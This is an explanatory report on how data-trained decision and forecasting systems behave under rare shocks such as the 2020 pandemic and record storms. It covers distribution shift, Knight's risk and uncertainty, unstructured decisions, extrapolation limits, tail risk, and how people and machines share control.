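# AI decision systems in rare shocks, and the division of control between people and machines in unstructured decisions

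## What rare shocks and unstructured decisions are

In mid-March 2020, as lockdowns began, Canadian grocery stores sold 40 percent more than in the same period of 2019, according to Statistics Canada figures in Delve's *How AI can tame pandemic panic buying*. In the United States, the pandemic threw off the program Walmart's supply-chain managers use to predict how many diapers and garden hoses to keep on the shelves, according to The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work* (2020).

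Walmart's program is one of many that learn from past data and are used for decisions such as ordering stock, granting loans and blocking suspicious payments. All of them raise two problems. First, when an event occurs that the past data hardly contain, it is unclear how far to trust the program's output. Second, some decisions have no settled procedure, so someone has to work out which parts to give to a person and which to a machine. The evidence is mixed on the common view that machines fail in a crisis and that people should then take over.

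### The parts of a decision system

A decision system combines a learned prediction with a rule or policy that turns the prediction into an action, whether or not a person approves the action first. For example, *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025) describes a prototype for ordering stock. A model forecasts demand from each product's past sales and returns, its shelf life, suppliers' prices, delivery times and minimum orders, and outside facts such as promotions and holidays. The methods tried range from exponential smoothing (a weighted average in which recent sales count most) to neural networks, and the models are retrained as often as daily or weekly.

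A decision rule turns a forecast into an order. One common rule is to order *Q* more units when stock falls to *s* units. Another, the newsvendor rule, weighs the cost of running short against the cost of leftovers. If a missed sale costs a shop $3 and an unsold unit costs it $1, the best order is the quantity that covers demand with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. Using this rule requires the probability of each level of demand and two cost figures that somebody in the business has to choose.

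The action is then to send the order to the supplier, and the sales that follow go back into the data as feedback. This feedback can be misleading, because an empty shelf produces no sales however many customers wanted the product, and a model retrained on those sales will forecast too little demand.

The British supermarket chain Morrisons automates over 13 million ordering decisions a day across 491 stores, according to the company in Chain Store Age's *Supermarket chain taps AI to improve automated replenishment*. That is more than 26,000 per store, too many for staff to make by hand.

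An order can be wrong because the forecast was wrong or because the ordering rule was, and researchers disagree about which to fix. Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023) argue for changing the rule in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, because traditional methods fix a reordering policy once, and a fixed policy could not adjust to changes like those of the Covid-19 crisis. *A Simulation Environment and Reinforcement Learning Method for Waste Reduction* (2022) relies on the forecast instead. It argues that an ordering policy that follows a forecast should be more reliable during lockdowns, pandemics and canal blockades, because the forecast can take such events into account. This is a strong assumption, because if a model's data contain no lockdown, its forecast will reflect one only after somebody has built it in.

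### Three kinds of distribution shift

A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data it learned from. Distribution shift, which many statisticians call dataset shift, is a change between those situations and the ones the model meets in use. Write X for the inputs (a loan applicant's income, say) and Y for the outcome (whether the applicant repays). *Shift Happens* (2021) counts any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) as a shift. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

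P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y),

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves. The usual names, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) takes from a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, are covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift.

In covariate shift the inputs change. P(X) moves, while P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome for a given input, stays where it was. The example in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) is a growing economy in which wages rise, so that a credit model based on income slowly goes stale. Lenders start to see applicants with incomes that were rare in the old data, and there the model has to extrapolate. (The example is not perfectly clean. If everyone earns more and prices rise too, a given income no longer means what it did, and then P(Y|X)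 has moved as well.)

In prior probability shift, the frequency of outcomes changes. Suppose 10 percent of a clinic's coughing patients have flu in October and 40 percent in January. Flu produces the same symptoms in both months, so P(X|Y) stays the same, but a patient with any given set of symptoms is now more likely to have flu. The overall odds of flu among these patients have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so each patient's odds must also be multiplied by six. If the October model gives a patient a 20 percent chance of flu, or odds of 1:4, the corrected odds are 3:2, or 60 percent. Bayes' theorem gives this correction exactly if someone knows the new share of flu cases.

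Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In ordinary times, a sudden run of power-tool purchases on a card suggested theft. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* recounts that in the spring of 2020 it mostly meant people were stuck at home, and that the fraud-detection company Featurespace had to revamp its models, which used to raise alerts at such spikes. Simple reweighting does not help here because nobody yet knows how the relation has changed.

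The three kinds are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that a single change can count as both covariate shift and prior probability shift unless the definitions include a further condition. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, the data alone are not enough to tell which of those two has happened. It deals with estimating how common each outcome is among new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. A lender in the first weeks of a recession faces much the same problem, because it has the new applications but the defaults are still months away.

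A shock is a rare, sudden, high-impact event that causes a distribution shift. Distributions can also shift without a shock, as when wages grow. A pandemic can cause all three kinds of distribution shift within two weeks, and a correction designed for one may make the others worse.

### Gray swans, black swans and unknown odds

A gray swan is an extreme event of a foreseeable kind that is absent, or nearly absent, from the record. A black swan is an extreme event of a kind nobody had foreseen. In weather research, the method in *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) starts from the observed conditions around a real storm and searches for a nearby starting state from which a simulation produces something far worse, such as a storm like Hurricane Sandy of 2012. Researchers can run this search because they can describe the kind of event they are looking for, which they can't do for a black swan.

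Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Nassim Taleb, who popularized the term, insists on this in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where the turkey's slaughter is a black swan to the turkey but a white swan, an expected event, to the butcher. He extends the point to statistical models. Under the bell curve, a deviation of four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of two. Under a power law with exponent 2, doubling the size of an event makes it only four times rarer, however large it was to begin with. A statistician who uses the power law therefore expects to see, eventually, an event that a colleague using the bell curve has in effect ruled out. Covid-19 fits the same pattern. Epidemiologists had long expected a pandemic of some kind, but a sales forecast fitted to a few ordinary years included no data that could have predicted one.

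The definition of a black swan is disputed. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, say the field lacks a comprehensive one, and they reject the standard view that black swans come only from a changing, unpredictable environment. They argue that rare disasters can also occur in an unchanging environment, when people misjudge how likely or how costly an event is. If so, some black swans result from human misperception, which weakens the case for relying on human judgement as the remedy.

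The economist Frank Knight drew an older distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not. His example of risk is a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. Nobody knows which bottle will burst next, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the loss is a fixed cost, like wages. Fire insurance turns losses on buildings into a fixed cost by pooling many owners. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer considering whether to expand a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome and how reliable that estimate is, but has no group of similar cases against which to check either estimate.

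Knight did not think the line was sharp. He allowed every gradation between a well-sorted class of fire risks and a wholly unique judgement, and he granted that the distinction makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated case, who must act on some figure either way. He wrote that confidence that past proportions will hold in the future is itself a judgement. Learned models depend on that judgement too, and it fails under distribution shift. He also warned that an estimate has the same form as a measured probability. A model's output of "75 percent" looks the same for the ten-thousandth ordinary week and for the first week of a lockdown. One can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, only over a group of cases, and there is no such group yet for the lockdown week.

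Pooling across stores also stops working in a shock. Ordinary forecast errors largely cancel across hundreds of stores, because one shop runs short of pasta while another has too much. In a shock, the errors are all in the same direction, so they add up.

Gray and black swans do not correspond exactly to risk and uncertainty. People can know what kind of storm to fear without having a usable estimate of how often it will come, and most gray swans are probably like that. Knight includes black swans almost as an afterthought, adding to his list of uncertainties events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgement.

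### Decisions without a procedure

Besides not knowing the odds, people sometimes do not know what their options are or what standard to compare them by. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon divided decisions into programmed and nonprogrammed ones. A programmed decision is repetitive and well defined, and procedures exist for finding the answer. The OpenStax management textbook gives the example of deciding how much raw material to order, which is close to Walmart's problem in a normal week. A UNC course page describes a nonprogrammed decision as novel and poorly defined, with no existing procedure for finding the answer.

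Simon later made the contrast less absolute. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he argued that no formal definition of a well-structured problem is possible. Problems meet criteria, such as having a definite test for a proposed solution, to a greater or lesser degree, and whether they meet them depends partly on the power of the person or machine solving them. The boundary therefore moves as methods improve, and a list of decisions reserved for humans may be out of date a decade later.

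Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt (1976) give the most useful definition for organisations in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, which develops a framework of phases from an empirical study of 25 decision processes. They define a decision as a specific commitment to action, usually of resources. They call a decision process unstructured when the organisation has not met it in quite the same form before and has no explicit, ready-made set of responses to it. They use "strategic" separately, to mean important in the actions taken, the resources committed or the precedents set. For example, a small shop deciding for the first time whether to host a wedding faces an unstructured decision that is hardly strategic.

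Unstructured decisions also differ from uncertain ones. A bet on a horse that has never raced is uncertain because the odds are unknown, but the options and the goal are clear. Designing a war memorial is unstructured because the main difficulty is working out what people want from it.

Mintzberg himself came to doubt part of the picture. In 1995, Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues objected that research on organisations relied too heavily on the assumption that decisions are identifiable outcomes of separable processes. The objection matters for any plan to divide decisions between people and machines, because if a commitment builds up gradually from many small steps, there may be no single moment at which to hand it to someone.

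### How a shock turns routine into improvisation

Ordering toilet paper was a programmed decision in February 2020, but by the end of March it had become an unstructured one for many retailers. Because a shock can change a decision in this way, how machines behave in shocks and how people and machines divide decisions belong in the same report. The ordering procedure broke down in three places.

The available options changed. A rule that picks the best quantity to order is of little use when the supplier cannot deliver in time, and RetailWire asked whether ordering systems would keep creating orders for unavailable products. The goals changed too. Gizmodo reported that Amazon had to adjust its purchasing, logistics and third-party selling to put higher-priority items first, and struggled to do so at the start. An objective that balances lost sales against unsold stock does not account for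 which products people need most. The meaning of the data also changed. RetailWire worried that a system would treat panic buying as a real trend and raise its orders just as demand dropped because customers had full cupboards.

SAP, whose software does this kind of forecasting, told its customers on 31 March 2020 that nobody really knew how sales would develop and that they now needed to intervene by hand (*Forecast configuration guidelines to cope with hoarding and out of stocks*, 2020). Much of the intervention it advised was reconfiguring the forecasting software, so people were already building a new procedure. Amazon vice-president Alicia Boler Davis later credited machine learning and AI along with improvisation, in Northwestern University's *How Amazon Moved Faster Than Ever During the Pandemic* (2021). Amazon had an interest in crediting both, but her account does not describe people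 simply switching the machines off.

A shock does not always have this effect. If demand doubles but suppliers keep delivering and the goals stay the same, the old rule may work well with a new number in it. When the procedure does break down, a person will not necessarily choose better than the program, because the person may have no more experience of the event than the program has data on it.

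### Four meanings of control

"Taking control" is also ambiguous, because control over a decision can mean at least four things: setting the goals, proposing the options, choosing among them, or vetoing someone else's choice. Someone who fixes the $3 and the $1 in the newsvendor rule is setting goals. A single ordering system may have executives set the goals, a program propose quantities, a store manager pick one, and a regional office with the power to block it.

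The powers to choose orders, veto them and set the goals behind them differ a great deal in a crisis. A manager who can only veto can stop an order for 500 garden hoses but cannot order disinfectant. With more than 26,000 decisions per store per day, no manager can choose each order, and a manager with the right to veto every order could not review most of them. Managers can still set goals at that scale, because one decision to put medical supplies ahead of garden furniture can govern millions of orders. Goal-setting is also the power that people are most likely to forget they are using in quiet times, when the rule still contains last year's cost figures.

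## Why systems trained on past data fail in a shock

A supermarket's forecast for the first week of a lockdown can be badly wrong even if the model passed every test the year before. The model's data may contain no such week, and its training may favour forecasts that understate extremes. Signals that used to predict sales may have changed meaning. The shop's own orders, and customers' reactions to empty shelves, may also have distorted the sales figures. These causes usually act together in a shock, but they need different fixes, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

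### Missing data

Covariate shift is the easiest case to analyse, because the inputs change while their relation to the outcome holds. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurred in the old data, q(x) how often it occurs now, and L(x) the model's average loss in that situation. The expected loss now is

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · L(x), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

So a shop can in principle estimate its losses in the new situation from its old records by counting each old case w(x) times. If rainy days have become three times as common, each old rainy day counts three times. The shop can also retrain its model with the same weights.

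Reweighting past data becomes unreliable where p(x) is close to zero. Suppose panic-buying days were 1 in 10,000 before and are half of all days now. Each past panic day then gets a weight of 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, and each ordinary day a weight of about 0.5. A shop with 1,000 days of records most likely has no panic day to reweight. A chain with 10,000 days of records across its stores can expect one, which will carry half the total weight. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by the average squared weight, which makes the 10,000 days worth about four equally weighted days.

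Reweighting past data can still work when some weights are very large. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the new ones have density −log(x), so the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. The paper proves that a method that caps the weights still converges on the right answer if, among other conditions, very large weights are rare enough that the average of the weights raised to some power greater than 2 is finite. With a limited number of records, though, capping gives too little influence to the cases with the largest weights, which are the cases that matter in a shock.

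If p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, the weight does not exist, so reweighting old records cannot produce an estimate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also points out that where old and new inputs do not overlap, the question of whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed is ill-defined, because there is no old relation at those inputs to compare with.

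Such gaps are common. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, a set of physics tests for river models, describe a river basin by six quantities with ten levels each, which makes a million combinations. Forty years of daily records contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5 percent of them. (Many of the combinations could never occur, so the figure overstates the problem somewhat.)

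### What a model returns outside its data

A model still returns a number when an input is unlike anything in its training data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that flexible models are built on almost no assumptions about how the data arose, so they can fit complicated patterns where data are dense but behave arbitrarily where there are no data.

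When a shock pushes inputs beyond the range of the training data, a model's forecast depends on how the model is built. Models made of decision trees return the value learned at the edge of the old range for every input beyond it, as *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) describes. If a shop's busiest day on record had 900 customers, a tree model forecasts the same sales for 5,000 customers as for 900. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that neural networks made of S-shaped units also flatten out, approaching a constant exponentially fast beyond the training range. Networks made of ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, extend their last sloped or flat piece indefinitely, according to *Exactness at Inference* (2026). Two models can therefore fit the old data equally well and give very different forecasts for the same shock.

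Sources disagree about whether a network's output gives any warning that an input is unlike the training data. *Exactness at Inference* argues that it does not, because the network performs the same operation on strange inputs as on familiar ones. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards the best guess possible without seeing any input, and classifiers' probabilities tend to become less confident. A detector might use that drift, but the resulting predictions are still poor forecasts, since the old overall average is a bad guide to the first week of a lockdown.

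Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, measured how a flood model's predictions level off in extreme rain. They trained an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs, on daily records from 196 Swiss river catchments. They then tested it on artificial rainstorms of the sizes engineers plan for, up to storms expected once in 300 years. The trained network's weights implied a theoretical limit of 73 mm of runoff a day, but its predictions never exceeded 60 mm, even with an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. In the three catchments with the strongest response, moving from a 50-year to a 300-year storm increased the rain by 39 percent but the predicted runoff by only 6 percent. This happened partly because the network's gates, which control what enters its memory, filtered out much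 of the extreme rain.

Missing data cannot fully explain this ceiling. The training record included a flood of 183 mm, and runoff exceeded 73 mm on 66 days, about 0.01 percent of the data. Baste and colleagues could not determine why the model failed to learn from those days, but the possible causes they suggest include the rarity of the floods, noise in the measurements and the use of squared error in training.

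### Why squared error mutes extremes

Many forecasting models learn by minimising squared error. Fix an input x, let m be the average outcome for that input, E[Y|x], and let c be the forecast. Then

E[(Y − c)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + 2(m − c) · E[Y − m | x] + (m − c)².

The middle term is zero, because Y − m averages to zero. The first term is the variance of Y, which the forecast cannot affect. The error is therefore smallest when c = m, so this kind of training pushes a model towards the conditional mean.

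Suppose that after a certain kind of news report, a shop has a 90 percent chance of selling 100 packs of pasta and a 10 percent chance of selling 600. The conditional mean, 150 packs, is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, but demand is never 150, and the forecast gives no sign of a possible rush. The mean is also the wrong input for the newsvendor rule, which needs the probability of each level of demand. At the earlier costs of $3 for a missed sale and $1 for an unsold pack, the shop should order 100 packs, which cover demand 90 percent of the time. If a missed sale cost $19, the shop would need to cover demand at least 95 percent of the time and should order 600.

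A related effect in weather forecasting is called the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the storm where it was and once for predicting it where it was not. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) analyses a simple case in which outcomes vary around zero with standard deviation 1, forecasts have standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. The mean squared error is 1 + σ² − 2ρσ, which is smallest at σ = ρ. A model whose forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes therefore minimises its error by predicting swings half as large as those in the outcomes, and the muting is strongest where the model can predict least.

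One remedy is to penalise errors on extreme events more heavily during training. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) gave more weight to heavy rain and strong radar echoes, because more than 90 percent of its training samples were low-threshold events. It kept the weights bounded, since unbounded weights can destabilise training. Baste and colleagues also tried other loss functions on their flood model, but this only partly eased the problem.

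Underprediction of extreme events is, on its own, weak evidence that a model failed to extrapolate, which matters for tests on record weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) proves that even an ideal mean forecast looks too low on a selection of observed extremes. In the pasta example, the forecast of 150 packs is exactly the right mean, but it is 450 short whenever the rush comes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that scoring forecasts only on the occasions when an extreme event occurred also rewards false alarms. Under such a score, the best forecast in the pasta example is 600 every time.

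### Familiar inputs that mislead

In January 2020, ten years of steady employment at an airline would have looked like a good sign on a loan application. By April, the same entry no longer meant the same thing, a change called concept shift. Because the input is still familiar, its weight q(x)/p(x) may be close to 1, in which case reweighting changes little. A check for unusual inputs would not flag it either. No amount of data from before the shock can correct for this change.

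A signal can also become unreliable, either gradually or suddenly. Early in the pandemic, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described an example of each. In 2008 Google built a model that predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, apparently because search behaviour had changed, and Google dropped it in 2015. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and within minutes the Dow Jones index had temporarily lost $136 billion in value. CSET suspects that trading programs treated the tweet as reliable because the agency had so rarely been wrong, but says the full story is unknown.

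*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared XGBoost, which is built from decision trees, with TabPFN v2, a pretrained neural network, on tabular data. Both were less accurate on datasets with concept shift than on datasets with covariate shift. The two kinds of shift were tested on different datasets, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the datasets were.

### Predictions that change the data

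CSET attributes part of the change in flu searches to Google's own changes to its product. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the general argument about models that governments used to choose economic policy. People adjust their habits when a policy changes, so a relation estimated under the old policy is a poor guide to the effects of a new one. A shock brings many new policies at once, and people react to each of them.

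*Performative Prediction* (2020) brought a version of this problem into machine learning. In its example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that the high rate can itself make default more likely, so the prediction can help make itself true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that borrowers may also change their finances to suit the model, until the model no longer works.

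The usual response is to retrain on newer data. Retraining can reach a point where each new model matches the last, even though a different model would give better results. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) distinguishes such a stable model from the best one. If a bank always charges a group of borrowers high rates and they often default, each retrained model will again predict frequent defaults. The bank never learns how many would have repaid at a lower rate.

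Covid-19 forecasts had the same difficulty over a shorter period. According to CSET, policy changes kept altering both how many people fell ill and how many got tested. Most of the models that worked looked only five days ahead. Policy changes also make it hard to judge forecasts afterwards. If a government locks down because of a forecast of many deaths, the forecast will probably turn out too high, but it may still have been the most useful one.

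### How an average hides the tail

These failures may not show up in a system's average performance. In an invented example, a machine loses 1 on a normal day and 50 on a shock day, while a person loses 2 and 30. If shocks fall on 1 percent of days, the machine's average loss is 1.49 and the person's is 2.28. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. For the worst 1 percent of days, it is 50 for the machine and 30 for the person.

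| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a normal day | 1 | 2 |
| Loss on a shock day | 50 | 30 |
| Average loss | 1.49 | 2.28 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of days | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of days | 50 | 30 |

The machine does better on average, but the person does better on both measures of the tail. The calculation doesn't determine which measure to use. A shop should use the average if it can absorb a bad week, and the tail if one bad week would bankrupt it. Choosing what share of days counts as the tail is part of setting the goals.

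The averages also depend on how common shocks are. If s is the share of shock days, the person does better on average once

50s + (1 − s) > 30s + 2(1 − s),

which simplifies to s > 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Now let the machine lose 500 on a shock day instead of 50. The threshold falls to 1/471, or about 0.21 percent. On normal days the two machines are identical.

Real models can likewise have serious faults and still get good standard scores. Hydrologists grade a river model by its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match with the observed flow and 0 for a model no better than the average flow. Li and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same record, one of which sent 15 percent of its water to a sink that did not appear in its outputs. The faulty model scored 0.93 and the sound one 0.97, and anything above 0.75 is very good under a widely cited guideline. In ordinary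 testing, the Swiss flood model with the ceiling had a median score of 0.84, higher than the 0.79 of the physics-based hybrid that Baste and colleagues compared it with.

### How much quiet history is enough

Suppose the machine has run for n days without a shock. If shocks strike independently at a constant daily rate r, the probability of n quiet days in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

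n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r,

a formula that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses in its exact form. Read the other way, it is the rule of three: no event in n days bounds the daily rate at about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Doctors use it for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, writing in 1983, with a seminal warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

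It takes about 63 quiet days to show that shocks are rarer than the 4.8 percent threshold, and about 1,400, or nearly four years, to show that they are rarer than 0.21 percent. If the machine loses L on a shock day, the threshold is 1/(L − 29) and the quiet history needed is about 3(L − 29) days. At a loss of 5,000, that comes to 41 years. The evidence needed grows in proportion to the size of the disaster, and a quiet record does not show how large a disaster would be.

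The formula understates the problem because days are not independent draws. A sixty-day lockdown is one event, so four quiet years hold fewer than 1,400 separate chances for a shock to appear. The rate of shocks can also change. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) identifies a similar limit for safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Below a certain rate of harm, a test of any feasible size that finds no harmful output does not provide informative evidence of safety.

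### Heavy tails

The example so far assumes that every shock causes the same loss. Real losses vary, and if their distribution has a heavy tail, a few enormous losses account for much of the average. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of losing 10,000, and otherwise loses 1. Its true average loss is about 2 per day. About 90 percent of 1,000-day records contain no disaster and show an average of exactly 1, while the rest show about 11 or more. The sample mean is correct on average across all possible histories, but a manager has only one, and it will probably understate the average loss by half.

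With a power law, this problem occurs at every scale, because losses rarer and larger than any on record always still affect the mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* therefore recommends first estimating the shape of the tail and then calculating a "shadow mean" from it, instead of averaging the observations. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to deaths in wars. When small wars are included, the shadow mean is almost three times the sample mean.

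Extreme value theory supplies the usual formula for the tail. For losses above a high threshold u, Engelke and colleagues give the approximation

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ the heaviness of the tail. It holds for most well-known distributions. Analysts fit σ and γ to the moderately large losses they have and extend the curve to losses nobody has seen. The average excess over the threshold is then σ/(1 − γ), provided γ is below 1. With σ = 10, that gives 20 if γ is 0.5 and 50 if γ is 0.8, and the handful of large losses in a typical record often can't tell those two values apart.

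The formula also assumes that future extremes come from the same distribution as past ones. That is a fair assumption for many gray swans, such as a bigger storm of a known kind, but the formula doesn't help when the shock has changed the distribution.

### When learned models do extrapolate

Learned models can go beyond their data only if an assumption ties the new situation to the old one, because infinitely many curves fit the old data equally well but differ elsewhere. Engelke and colleagues review several assumptions that work. For instance, if the curve cannot bend more sharply outside the range of the data than inside it, a statistician can calculate upper and lower bounds on its values outside that range. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) derives conditions that guarantee extrapolation. They depend on how smooth the underlying process is, how far outside the old range the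 new case lies, and how much of the input the shift affects.

Missing data matter much less if the model has the right form. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites a proof for a class of models with a fixed number of parameters. If such a model is correctly specified, ordinary training on the old data, without reweighting, is as good as any method can be under covariate shift. For example, a straight line fitted to data between 0 and 10 also works at 50 if the true relationship is a straight line. But in a shock it is hard to check whether the model has the right form.

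A difference between known cases can also apply to a new case. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) counts a new task as reachable if it is a known task plus a change already seen in training. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of analogy to materials and molecules with properties beyond the range of the training data. Its method found three times the share of extreme materials that methods without analogies found, and two and a half times the share of extreme molecules.

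Data from other places can help because one region's unprecedented flood may be on record in another. Baste and colleagues raised their network's practical ceiling from 60 to 75 mm a day by enlarging it, then to 110 by adding records from 531 American catchments. That is still well below the 183 mm flood in the Swiss data. Many claims of successful transfer are also weaker than they look. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined over 700 tasks that were supposed to lie outside the training data. The tasks that models did well on mostly turned out to lie inside it. On the hard ones, more data or longer training improved the results little or made them worse.

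Building theory into a model is the most promising way to make past data useful in a shock, though it often makes the model somewhat less accurate in normal times. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared black-box algorithms with economic models of how people choose between lotteries, and found that the economic models transferred more reliably. According to the review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), the algorithms did better within a single domain, and the economic model did better specifically when the training and test data involved different lotteries. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* found much the same trade-off for ships.

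For floods, Baste and colleagues tested a hybrid model that passes rain through simulated stores of water, with a neural network setting the parameters. Its forecasts have no fixed ceiling. In the three catchments where 39 percent more rain raised the plain network's forecast by 6 percent, it raised the hybrid's by 51 percent. The hybrid is still imperfect because its forecasts rise almost in a straight line with rainfall, while hydrologists expect runoff to grow faster than rainfall once the ground is soaked.

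However, basing a model on physics does not guarantee that it behaves well. Li and colleagues found that conventional physics-based models passed 76 percent of the tests that could be scored, and AI-based models passed 74 percent. Almost half of the pairings of model and test could not be scored because the models did not output the necessary quantities, so this comparison is rough.

Households that stock up on toilet paper do not use it much faster. A retailer could build this constraint into its forecasts, although it is weaker than a law of physics. A forecast that accounted for what customers already had at home could predict the drop in sales after a rush of panic buying, even if its data included no earlier lockdown.

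## How AI weather models perform on record-breaking events

Weather forecasting has better measurements than any other field of how learned models behave in events missing from their data. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that covers the globe in cells a quarter of a degree wide. Hundreds of thousands of local temperature records are broken on land in one year, whereas a retailer had only the spring of 2020 to learn from. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change the weather, so researchers avoid the feedback that distorts data on loans and epidemics. They can also compare AI models with strong physics-based models, which weather centres have spent decades improving.

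### Physics-based and learned forecasts

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It has two forms, a single high-resolution run called HRES and an ensemble of 50 runs that start from slightly different conditions.

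An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere as input and outputs the state six or twelve hours later. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten days or more, and the whole run takes minutes. Deterministic models, such as FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, give one forecast. Their training usually minimises squared error or something close to it, which makes their forecasts of extremes too mild for the reasons given earlier. Probabilistic models, such as GenCast and WeatherNext 2, give dozens of different forecasts from the same starting state. If 16 of 64 forecasts exceed the existing record, the stated probability of a new record is 25 percent.

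AI weather models depend on physics-based models, which supply their training data and generally the starting conditions for their forecasts, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). If the physics-based models got worse, the AI forecasts would too.

### Hiding the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet without the strongest tropical cyclones to test whether it could extrapolate to them. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens, so the researchers deleted the samples from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics dropped below 988 hectopascals (hPa). That removed a quarter of the training data and roughly every cyclone of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained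 other copies on the full data, and on data missing a random quarter but no strong cyclones. They tested all the copies on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

Hurricane Lee of 2023 was typical. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in the reduced data, the model again predicted that it would weaken towards the values in its training data. The Swiss flood model had a similar ceiling, but the cause is clearer here. Deleting data at random did no harm, so the ceiling came from the missing storms rather than the smaller quantity of data.

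The forecast of a moderate cyclone contained no sign that it was unreliable, and ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem either. The reduced model did about as well as the full model on global weather and weaker cyclones. It even did about as well on the tracks of strong cyclones, because the large-scale winds that steer them are not rare.

The researchers also removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. In that ocean, the resulting models did much better than the model trained without any strong cyclones, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms they did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Deep storms outside the tropics stayed in the training data throughout but did not help. Their pressure can be as low as a strong cyclone's, but different physics drives them, and their wind and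 pressure are related differently. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not learn to forecast them from weaker cyclones alone.

The test covered only one deterministic model, which is now old. It was also severe, because the model had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 storms with no examples in between, while a real archive would usually contain some. It is still the cleanest evidence on extrapolation in weather, because the researchers knew exactly what the data lacked.

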